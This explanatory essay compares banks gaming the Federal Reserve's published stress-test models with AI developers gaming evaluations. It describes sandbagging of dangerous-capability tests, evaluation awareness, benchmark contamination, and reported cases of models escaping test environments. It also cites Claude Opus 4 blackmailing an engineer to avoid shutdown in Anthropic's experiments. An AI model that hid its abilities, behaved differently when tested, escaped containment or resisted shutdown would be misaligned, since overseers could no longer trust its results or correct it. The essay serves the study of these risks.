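In 2016 Daniel Tarullo, then the Federal Reserve governor in charge of supervision, defended keeping the Fed's models secret. He argued that if the Fed fully disclosed them, banks would fit their portfolios to the models' parameters and take risks that the test captured badly. This assumes that banks can tell where the models are wrong, which is plausible for large banks because they know more about their own borrowers than the supervisor does.

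The weak point in Tarullo's argument is that the models were never fully secret. Banks could learn a good deal about them from their own results, and in 2019 the Federal Reserve began to publish some equations, the main variables, and the models' results for hypothetical loan portfolios. Leitner and Williams warn that publishing results for hypothetical portfolios could make banks' holdings more alike. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published more detail, so a bank can now calculate the projected loss on a proposed loan before making it.

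Disclosure is also hard to reverse. The Federal Reserve can publish its models at any time if secrecy turns out to be a mistake, but Barr points out that once it has disclosed them, it cannot undo the disclosure until the models have changed materially. That is a good reason to start with a limited release or, as Barr wanted the Board to do, to ask for comments on whether to disclose before disclosing.

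### From a lawsuit to a rule

On December 23, 2024, the Federal Reserve announced that it would publish its models and scenarios for comment and average results over two years. Bank trade associations sued the same month, arguing that the law required the Federal Reserve to publish drafts of both. Barr says the Federal Reserve made the announcement both in anticipation of the lawsuit and in response to it. Bowman, who supported the changes, regretted that the Board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. The two sides then asked the court to pause the case while the Federal Reserve prepared its proposals. PwC's *Our Take* (2025) reported that the pause had been extended to October 15, 2025.

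The Board proposed the averaging in April 2025 and the disclosure on October 24. Barr voted against both. In his October dissent, he predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the models underestimate, do more window dressing, and use temporary hedges more. He also predicted that they would spend less on their own risk management and rely on the Federal Reserve's models instead.

Barr objected to changes in the models as well as to publishing them. Together, the new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about 1 percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, which Barr equates to $115bn of capital. The staff's own estimates agree, but they include an offset from the new revenue models:

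| Average effect on the projected fall in capital, 2024 and 2025 tests | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Credit risk | −0.4 |
| Securities | +0.1 |
| Market risk | −0.2 |
| Operational risk | −0.5 |
| Revenue and expenses | +0.7 |
| Total | −0.3 |

Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new revenue models would rely on banks' own estimates and so give banks a reason to make those estimates more optimistic. This part is still unsettled. When the Board adopted the final rules, it asked for further comments on how to model noninterest income.

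Barr dissented again in February 2026, when the Board froze banks' buffers until 2027. The Federal Reserve (2026) announced the freeze together with the final scenarios. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) describes the freeze as an early sign that the comment process makes the test stagnate, and a separate dissent criticizes model changes that made the 2026 test milder. A pause for the first round of comments is weak evidence of lasting stagnation. It may even have kept requirements slightly higher, because the fall in capital in the 2026 test was the smallest since the buffer began. But, as Barr points out, the buffers did not respond to changes in banks' risk for a year.

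The Board adopted the final rules by six votes to one on September 30, 2026 (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr voted against them. A Chinese news report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍), describes the rules as largely the same as the 2025 proposals.

### What a bank knows on the jump-off date

Each year the Federal Reserve will ask for comments on the scenarios and on any material changes to the models. The final rules also adjust the test's calendar. Under the proposed calendar, with the May deadline that KPMG reports, a test in 2028 would run like this:

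| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| By May 15, 2027 | Federal Reserve publishes full documentation of the 2027 models |
| September 30, 2027 | Jump-off date for the 2028 test |
| Around October 15, 2027 | Federal Reserve publishes draft scenarios, with at least 30 days for comments |
| By February 15, 2028 | Federal Reserve publishes final scenarios |
| By May 15, 2028 | Federal Reserve publishes full documentation of the 2028 models |
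| June 2028 | Federal Reserve publishes results |

The proposal had good reason to move the jump-off date from December 31, which would have given banks about 11 weeks to adjust their balance sheets to the draft scenario. With the new date, a bank's balance sheet is already fixed when the draft appears. The bank can still lobby over the scenario, though, and it will know exactly which changes would help.

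Under this calendar, a bank can still fit its portfolio to the models. By September 30 it will have had the previous year's equations for more than four months, and it will know about any material changes the Federal Reserve has put out for comment. The proposal defined a change as material if it would move any bank's projected CET1 ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or all banks' ratios by an average of at least 0.1 points. Smaller corrections could take effect without comment. Serious errors would therefore take longest to fix, and banks could exploit them in the meantime.

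Banks can also predict much of the scenario. The Federal Reserve already had published guides for unemployment and house prices, and the proposal added seven more. Some of the guides are:

| Variable | Proposed guide |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | Rises by 3 to 5 points, and to at least 10% |
| Share prices | Fall by 50%, adjusted by half of the past year's change (up to 10 points) |
| Commercial property prices | Fall by 30% to 45% |
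| 10-year Treasury yield | Falls by 1 to 3 points, but not below 0.5% |

If share prices have risen 16% over the past year, the guide gives a fall of 50% plus half of 16%, or 58%. The 2026 scenario uses the same fall. A bank could calculate a figure like this before the Federal Reserve published it.

The guide for Treasury yields is more worrying. A 10-year bond gains roughly 8% in value for each percentage point that its yield falls. A bank that buys $10bn of these bonds before the jump-off date knows that the main scenario will raise their value by about $0.8bn or more, as long as yields have room to fall. Where the rules count such gains as capital, the gains would offset losses elsewhere. Yields often fall in recessions, so some credit for the bonds is fair. But the Levy Economics Institute objects that the scenarios leave out a recession in which costs push up inflation and the Federal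 Reserve keeps rates high. The bonds would add to the bank's losses in such a recession.

The guides make scenarios more predictable to limit how much the Federal Reserve can change the test's severity from year to year. Banks had complained about these changes. A bank still can't know the whole scenario in advance, because the draft left ranges for several variables. The fall in commercial property prices, for example, could be anywhere from 30% to 45%.

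### Two market shocks

Banks with large trading books will face two global market shocks each year, and the Federal Reserve will count whichever produces the larger loss. This makes it harder to profit from a hedge against one particular shock.

Suppose a bank would lose $5bn on its shares in either of two shocks. It also buys Treasury bonds that gain $3bn if yields fall and lose $3bn if they rise. If the test had only one shock, in which yields fall, the bonds would cut the bank's loss to $2bn. If yields rise in a second shock, the bank loses $8bn in that one. The Federal Reserve counts the larger loss, so the bonds now make the bank's result worse. Two shocks would give little protection against such trades if their effects were as similar as those of the two recessions in the 2014 test.

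The 2025 proposal would also make the date of the market shock harder to guess, by widening the window of possible dates from five months to the 12 months up to the jump-off date. As long as the Federal Reserve doesn't reveal the date before it has passed, a bank that wanted to hide its shares with a temporary swap would have to keep them off its books for a year, which would also remove the risk for that year.

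Another proposed change would have the opposite effect. The Federal Reserve planned to cut the number of prices and rates it shocks from more than 20,000 to about 2,300. A simpler shock is easier to explain and check, but it treats more positions alike, so a bank can choose the riskier of two positions that get the same treatment.

### Averaging over two years

The Federal Reserve will wait until 2028 to start averaging results, so that every averaged result comes from models that have been through public comment.

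Averaging barely changes the incentive to game. A bank that lowers its projected fall in capital by 0.3 points in one test gets half the benefit in each of two years. If it does this every year, it gets the full 0.3 points every year, as it would without averaging. Averaging also delays the response to real changes. If a bank's projected fall in capital goes from 3 points to 5 and stays there, its buffer (leaving out dividends) rises to 4% in the first year and 5% in the second.

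The Federal Reserve expects the changes to reduce the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about half. Averaging results over two years could produce most of that reduction by itself. With a two-year average, each new result replaces the one from two years earlier, and the buffer moves by half the difference between them. If results in different years are unrelated, this halves the typical yearly change. The reduction is smaller if results drift slowly, but either way the Federal Reserve could have made requirements much steadier without publishing any equations. The promised stability is therefore an argument for averaging, but only a weak one for disclosure.

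### How the Board answers the gaming objection

The Board's case for disclosure is partly that the balance sheet is fixed before the scenario appears, and partly that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure could lead to a "model monoculture", with banks all relying on the supervisor's models, and could delay model changes while risks build up in areas that the test treats lightly. They weigh these risks against public accountability, better models, better planning, and investors who can judge a bank's risks more accurately. At the final vote, Bowman said the changes would assure the public that losses and capital requirements reasonably reflected the risks banks take.

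The timing argument is sound for scenarios but doesn't apply to the models, which banks can study all year. The claim about investors is plausible, because an analyst can now check how much of a bank's good result comes from assets the model favors. But banks report far less about individual loans to the public than to the Federal Reserve, so analysts would often lack the data to run the models themselves.

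The Board also expects no material change in capital requirements. The staff estimated that the proposed changes to the models and market shocks would have lowered buffers by an average of 0.23 percentage points in the 2024 and 2025 tests. Because they calculated this from those years' tests, neither the estimate nor the Board's forecast accounts for banks later moving into assets that the published models favor. In the two-pool example, one such move saved the bank $0.8bn. On $500bn of risk-weighted assets that is 0.16 points, or about two-thirds of the staff's estimate. The errors in that example are invented, and the real ones could be much smaller. But Barr noted that the Board conceded in its proposal that gaming would increase and did not try to estimate the effect on capital.

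Barr would instead stop using the test to set capital. Most banks would have a fixed buffer of 2.5%, and those with large trading books would face an additional requirement tied to their trading risks. The legal argument for publishing the models would then no longer apply, so the Federal Reserve could keep them secret, change them quickly and run several scenarios a year. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, also wants the test to become a flexible supervisory tool that doesn't set capital requirements.

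Under this plan, banks would have much less reason to game the stress test. Barr accepts that the fixed buffers would reflect each bank's risks less well, and proposes individual requirements for exceptional cases. But the new trading requirement would also be a published formula, and banks already shrink their balance sheets at the end of the quarter to look better under the published leverage rule.

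## Which AI evaluations a developer has reason to game

A bank always wants its stress test to project smaller losses, but an AI developer wants high scores on some evaluations and low scores on others. How much a developer gains from gaming an evaluation depends on what customers, investors or governments do with the result. At the end of 2026, governments attach far weaker consequences to AI evaluations than the Federal Reserve does to a stress test, though three proposals in Congress would change that.

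### Four kinds of evaluation

Tests of general ability measure how well a model writes code, solves mathematics problems or completes office work. Customers and investors compare the scores, so a developer gains from a high one. Training the model on the test's questions, or on close copies of them, can raise its score without making it more useful. The developer has this incentive even without a regulator, much as banks in the EU test had reason to outperform one another even when there was no pass mark.

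With dangerous capabilities, the incentive points the other way. These tests measure what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm, for example by helping to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A high score can commit the developer to expensive protections or delay a release. The developer can keep the score low by putting little effort into elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing time and extra training that draw out a model's full ability. The number of attempts alone can decide the result. If *p* is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt and the attempts are independent, then

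Chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a 10% chance of solving each hacking problem on any one attempt, it will solve about 10% of the problems with one attempt at each and about 65% with ten. If the developer has promised extra protections for any model that scores above 50%, its choice of *k*, the number of attempts allowed per problem, determines whether the promise applies. Real problems vary in difficulty, so extra attempts usually raise the score less than in this example. An attacker who can see whether a break-in worked will keep trying, so for hacking the ten-attempt score is closer to the real danger.

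A low score can also reflect a real improvement. A developer that removes certain virology papers from the training data may produce a model with less knowledge of how to make viruses more dangerous. If the developer instead trains the model to refuse questions on the subject, and the evaluator counts each refusal as a wrong answer, the score falls just as far but the knowledge is still in the model.

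A third kind of evaluation tests the safeguards, such as refusals, filters and monitoring, that are meant to stop people from misusing a model. The developer wants the testers' attacks to fail. But strict filters also block biology students and security engineers with legitimate questions, which drives away customers. The developer therefore has a reason to run strict filters during the test and relax them afterward, which would be window dressing like the one-day share sale. Short tests also help the developer. If one harmful request in 1,000 gets through, a tester who makes 100 attempts has a 90% chance of seeing none succeed. With 3,000 attempts, that chance falls to 5%.

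Conduct tests measure whether a model deceives people, breaks its instructions or resists being shut down. A developer wants its model to score well on these tests, and it can raise the score by training the model on the test scenarios, even if the model behaves no better in other situations.

Developers' safety policies often connect the second and third kinds by allowing a model's release if its dangerous capabilities are below a threshold or its safeguards are strong enough to make up for them. A model that scores below the threshold doesn't have to pass the harder safeguards test, so developers gain more by gaming the capability test. The gain is largest for a model just above the threshold. A developer whose model is far below it has nothing to gain, like a bank whose stress capital buffer is already at the 2.5% floor.

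These incentives can vary. A company that sells to military or security agencies may want to demonstrate its model's hacking ability. Developers also need accurate results for their own decisions, since a disaster caused by their model would hurt them too.

### Laws in the EU and the states

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company that fails to do this up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the law. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of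 control over the model. The code sets standards for how rigorous the evaluations should be but doesn't name the tests, and each developer sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and what they will do about them. Developers must also report serious incidents and, when they release a new model, summarize their risk assessments. The state can seek up to $1m per violation, including for false statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53 doesn't name any tests, and no score can stop a release.

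New York and Illinois have also passed laws centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on this approach, in which developers write and publish safety frameworks.

Under such rules, an evaluation result matters mainly because of thresholds that the developer set itself. A developer that expects its next model to cross one can game the test or loosen the framework. California requires developers to publish and justify any material change to the framework, so outsiders can see that a threshold has moved. It is much harder for them to see that a developer gave its model three attempts at a problem instead of thirty.

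### Government testing and the White House accord

In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, setting up a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it. The government then asks a participating developer for access to such a model for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

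A developer that wants to release quickly would therefore prefer a low score. If a new model would earn $3m in profit a day, a 30-day delay costs up to $90m, which is comparable to the yearly gain from the bank's share sale. The delay costs less if customers buy later, and nothing if the government tests the model while the developer is still finishing its own checks.

Commentators dispute how voluntary the scheme is. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) likewise treats the administration's current approach as approval before release. If they are right, a developer risks more from the test than a 30-day wait. The administration had not published the framework as of mid-October, and Conner lists which models it covers and who has access to it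 as open questions.

The secrecy makes it hard to train a model on the benchmark's questions. Banks learned about the Federal Reserve's hidden models from their stress test results, and a developer could try the same. But if the government tells the developer only whether a model exceeded the threshold, the developer will learn much less from each test than banks did from loss rates for every type of loan. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the government can catch errors in a classified standard that one official both sets and applies. An error that makes models look weaker than they are could last a long time, since developers would have no reason to complain.

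The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute also test models before release, by agreement with developers. The UK institute has no power to block a release. A bad result may embarrass the developer or persuade it to fix something, but it doesn't legally require the developer to do anything.

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of oversight they agreed to: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it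 morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will write the standards themselves, so for now they have more to gain from choosing lenient standards than from gaming a test under strict ones.

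| Regime | Binding? | Tests named in advance? | What depends on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act yes, code no | No, only risks to assess | Safeguards under the developer's own criteria; fines for breaching the Act |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | What the developer must publish, and protections it has promised |
| Executive Order 14409 | No, though some call it licensing in practice | Classified benchmark | Up to 30 days of government access before release |
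| UK AI Security Institute | No | No fixed list | Nothing automatic |
| White House accord | No | No | Nothing automatic |

None of these regimes combines a published test with a known pass mark and an automatic penalty. The US stress test comes close now that its models are public. The cyber benchmark has a threshold and a consequence, but developers can't study it openly.

### Three proposals that would raise the stakes

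The federal bills would give the government much more power over a release. Hashim and colleagues describe three proposals with the same basic design, none of them law. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous models. Since the regulator would create the evaluations later, developers can't yet know which tests they would face.

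| Proposal | Who would test | What would depend on the result |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Possible government block, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Approval, which every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compliance with government safety standards, and possible government block |

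MONITOR would give developers the simplest reason to game an evaluation, because they could not sell a model without approval. The SAFE AI Act would be harder to game in one respect, because its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, leaving the developer less opportunity to prepare a special version for the test. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

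The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Developers usually want high scores on tests of general ability, but such a limit could give them a reason to make gains look smaller. Suppose CAISI allowed a gain of 10 points on some test from one model to the next, and a developer's old model scored 50 and its new one 65. The developer could retest the old model with better tools, raising its score to 56, without giving the new model the same tools. The measured gain would then fall from 15 points to 9. CAISI could avoid this by limiting inputs such as computing power instead, which the draft also allows.

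None of the three current federal proposals would override stronger state laws, so a developer might have to satisfy a federal evaluator and also follow the framework it published in California. An earlier draft from June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

A legal requirement to test does little if the agency can't keep up with new models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem about a framework OpenAI proposed, under which CAISI would need enough staff and tools for every frontier release. An overstretched agency would probably rely more on developers' own results, over which developers have the most discretion.

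### How the bank methods carry over

Each of the main ways to game a stress test has a counterpart in AI:

| What a bank can adjust | What an AI developer can adjust | Example of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Balance sheet on the measurement date | Version of the model that evaluators test | Strict filters for evaluators, looser ones for customers |
| Portfolio, to suit the supervisor's model | Training data, to suit a known test | Training on close copies of the test's scenarios |
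| Its own loss models | Its own evaluations | Few attempts and weak tools in a test of hacking ability |

The comparison between a bank's portfolio and a developer's training data is the weakest. A bank can change its loans without changing its total risk, but training on a test changes the model, and some of what it learns may carry over to real tasks. An evaluator would need new questions on the same subject to measure how much carries over.

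### Where the comparison weakens

A bank has to pay to move its assets and find someone else to hold them, as in the swap of shares for bonds. An AI developer can direct evaluators to a different version of its model by changing a setting on its servers. Preparing that version may cost money, but the developer doesn't need a trading partner. It could also make the switch with a handful of its own employees, so fewer people could leak it.

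However, an evaluator can retest the same model years later, which a supervisor can't do with a bank's balance sheet. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can be stored unchanged. To check that the stored weights match those of the model on sale, the evaluator can compare their cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that would almost certainly differ if the weights did. If researchers later find a better way to draw out hacking ability, they can rerun the test on the same weights. A bank's loans from last December have partly been repaid by the time anyone doubts the result.

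This advantage depends on access to the weights, which developers guard closely. Matching hashes also prove only that the weights are the same. Customers use the weights together with instructions, filters and tools, any of which the developer can change without changing the weights.

Retesting is better at revealing a hidden ability than at proving that one is absent. If a developer reports that its model couldn't break into a test network, and a second team then gets the model to do it, the first result was too low. If the second team also fails, both teams may have missed the right method. Even when a retest shows that the first result was wrong, it doesn't prove gaming, because the developer may have tried honestly and lacked the better method.

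Unlike a loan under a supervisor's review, a model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80% of the test scenarios, the evaluator will measure a rate of 1%. Rerunning the test on the same weights won't correct this, because the model will probably recognize the same scenarios again.

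A developer may game an evaluation without intending to. If it rewards good behavior mainly in artificial scenarios, the model may learn to behave well in scenarios that look artificial. Similarly, a bank's lending desks can drift, without anyone planning it, toward loans that do well in the supervisor's model. The developer still benefits from the flattering result and has a commercial reason not to look too hard for the cause.

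### Known incidents and what they establish

In 2025 Meta entered a customized version of its Llama 4 model on a public leaderboard and released a different one, but the leaderboard was not a government evaluation. In the 2026 incidents that Mascellino reports, companies failed to contain models during tests, which is different from improving the models' scores. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments.

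To confirm that a developer had gamed a government evaluation, an investigator would have to show that the result misrepresented the model and that the developer's choices caused this. Outsiders can hardly do so for the US cyber benchmark while it stays classified. The accord's auditors will report to a committee of each company's board, and the companies' published commitments set no date for publishing the auditors' findings. A lack of public cases would therefore be weak evidence that developers don't game government tests.

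## Training AI models toward known tests

An AI developer that knows a test can raise its model's score by changing what the model learns, sometimes without intending to. The best evidence comes from public benchmarks and developers' own safety tests.

### How a test enters training

The most direct way a model gets trained toward a known test is through contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in its training data. Developers train models on text and code from the internet, so a test posted online may well be included, usually by accident. Benchmark creators can put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can find and remove them. A developer that carelessly skips this search saves some work and gets an inflated score, even if nobody intended to cheat.

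Removing exact copies of test questions from the training data still leaves examples written to resemble them. Developers produce these examples on purpose, often by having a model write thousands of variations on a known question. They may have a good reason, since practice with spreadsheets is the obvious remedy for a model that does badly on a test of spreadsheet work. But a developer that cared only about the score might use the same material.

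A test can also shape training when nothing in the data resembles it. Developers try different mixtures of data and keep the ones that raise the score. Suppose two mixtures produce equally good models, each able to solve 80% of all questions of the kind tested. On a 500-question test, chance will typically move each score by a point or two, and the higher of the two will be about 1 point too high on average. A team that makes many choices this way raises its score partly through luck, and that part of the gain won't carry over to other questions. Choosing which finished model to submit has a similar effect.

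No one can tell from the score alone which of these things happened, or whether anyone intended it. To establish intent, an investigator would need training records or internal messages, such as a warning about contamination that managers ignored. But outsiders can estimate how much a score overstates a model's ability.

### Public score minus fresh score

The basic measurement is:

Gap = score on the public test − score on a fresh test of equal difficulty

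In the two-pool example, nobody could learn the true loss rates until a crisis. An AI evaluator can write new questions at any time.

Suppose a model scores 80% on 500 public questions and 74% on a fresh set, a gap of 6 points. Some of that could be luck, because each test contains only a sample of the questions that its authors could have asked. The standard error of the gap is

√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*₂ )

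where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two scores as fractions, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of questions. The likely range of the gap depends heavily on the size of the fresh test:

| Fresh questions | Standard error | 95% range for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.7 points | 0.8 to 11.2 points |
| 100 | 4.7 points | −3.3 to 15.3 points |

With 500 fresh questions, luck is an unlikely explanation for the whole gap. With 100, the same 6 points could easily be chance.

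The formula assumes that the two tests are equally hard, which is difficult to arrange. If the new questions are harder, a gap will appear even for a model that was never trained on the public test. Evaluators can compare the tests' difficulty by giving both to people, or to a model trained before the public test existed.

Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI made the best-known comparison of this kind in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They wrote more than 1,000 new problems, called GSM1k, to match the difficulty and style of a public test called GSM8k. Some models, notably in the Phi and Mistral families, did worse on the new problems, by up to 8 percentage points in the final version of the paper. The leading models of the time showed little or no gap. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k questions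 word for word tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that the gaps came partly from memorization. But even the models with large gaps could solve many of the new problems, so they had also learned some arithmetic.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests models on real programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the code from before the fix. A grader then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The company had a safety reason to want an accurate score, because its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) made solving such problems part of the criteria for a "medium" risk that a model could act autonomously.

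In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty grading and contamination as the reasons.

To check the grading, OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests depended on particular details of the code that the description didn't require. One test accepted only solutions containing a function called "get_annotation", a name the description didn't mention. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description omitted.

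OpenAI audited only problems that had given a model trouble, so the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the rest. The 82 faulty problems are still 16% of the whole benchmark. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "flawed".

OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per problem to get each model to produce details that could have come only from its training. All three reproduced parts of some problems or their fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID, produced the corrected code and the exact line numbers of the change.

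Contamination does more damage when the grading is faulty. If a test accepts only a function name that the problem description doesn't mention, a model that remembers the original fix will pass, while one that solves the problem in its own way will fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning when the project had introduced an option that the tests required but the description didn't mention.

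Scores continued to rise after OpenAI withdrew. By September 2026 the top score was 97%, for Claude Opus 5, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. That is 15 failures on 500 problems. If Vals AI used the original problems and tests, the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers judged seriously flawed. It could have memorized the solutions. But a strong model might also guess an unmentioned function name from the conventions in the surrounding code, and OpenAI may have been too quick to call these problems almost impossible.

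The size of the contamination effect is still unknown. OpenAI reports evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it doesn't estimate how many points this added to any score. The examples also don't suggest that developers meant to game the test. The projects and their fixes are public, and developers train on public code to make models better at programming.

A model's scores on SWE-bench Verified and its replacement could differ because of contamination, difficulty or bad grading, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of contamination either. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. The same kind of questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model could recite a complete fix. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro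 tasks were broken.

For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI testing organization METR asked four people who maintain three of the SWE-bench projects whether they would accept AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic grader. They would have rejected many of them. This is good evidence that the grader overstated how useful the code was, but this check can't detect contamination, because a model that remembered the original fix would be submitting code that the project had already accepted.

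Ganhotra (2026) proposes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard publish its checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of the problems. The second score would help most if someone also checked that the cleaner problems were as hard as the others.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Anyone could have trained on the answers to SWE-bench, but OpenAI was the only developer with access to most of FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had funded it. That December, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, far more than earlier models. Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support at about the same time, but didn't explain what OpenAI could see.

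In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finishing, for which OpenAI would receive only the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the arrangement, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have told them.

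Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, wanted OpenAI to disclose what it had access to and whether it had used that material to generate more training data, as Meyer (2025) reported in *Fortune*. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI told critics that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* objects that this promise would still allow OpenAI to use them for validation, for instance to decide which training method worked best. Nat McAleese, then at OpenAI, went further and said the company hadn't used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. If true, this rules out both training on the problems and choosing methods by their FrontierMath scores. But his assurance covers only those two models, and outsiders couldn't verify it.

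The held-out problems later allowed a partial check on newer models. FrontierMath has a main set (Tiers 1–3) and a smaller set of exceptionally hard problems (Tier 4). The results below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* (for GPT-5 Pro), *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* (for GPT-5.2 Pro), and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (for GPT-5.4 Pro).

| Model and problem set | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not | Gap |
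|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | −14 points |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | −32 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 | −30 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | +10 points |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should have done better on the problems in the first column. They did worse on those problems in Tier 4, and Epoch AI saw no evidence of overfitting in the GPT-5.2 Pro result. It also reports that neither GPT-5.4 Pro gap is statistically significant.

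These results are somewhat reassuring, but they can't rule out a sizable advantage. By the formula above, the 95% range for the gap on Tiers 1–3 runs from about −5 to +25 points. On Tier 4, all three models did better on the held-out problems, so those problems may be easier, which could hide an advantage from access.

Epoch AI could address this by comparing OpenAI's models with those from developers that never had access. Suppose the other developers' models had an average gap of −40 points on Tier 4, while OpenAI's had a gap of −30. OpenAI's models would then be 10 points better than expected on the problems OpenAI could see. Economists used the same difference-in-differences method to compare tested and untested banks. But with only 48 problems, the estimate would be very rough.

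The problems also contained errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that corrected or removed the faulty problems, which made up 42% of the two sets. All the results in the table predate the update. Any wrong answers in the old key could still be useful, because a model that gave the same wrong answer might have seen the key.

A difference between OpenAI's scores and Epoch AI's would be weaker evidence of contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that OpenAI tested o3 on a different set of problems and may have given it better tools or more computing time.

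### Practice for a safety test

Developers can also train a model to pass a test of its conduct. In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models faced fictional dilemmas while working as autonomous assistants. In one, a model could avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer research account of the same work, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training this behavior out. They mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic had trained the underlying model before publishing the blackmail experiments, so its training data can't have included reports of them. Later models' training data may include such reports,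 which makes those models' good results on the published scenario harder to interpret.
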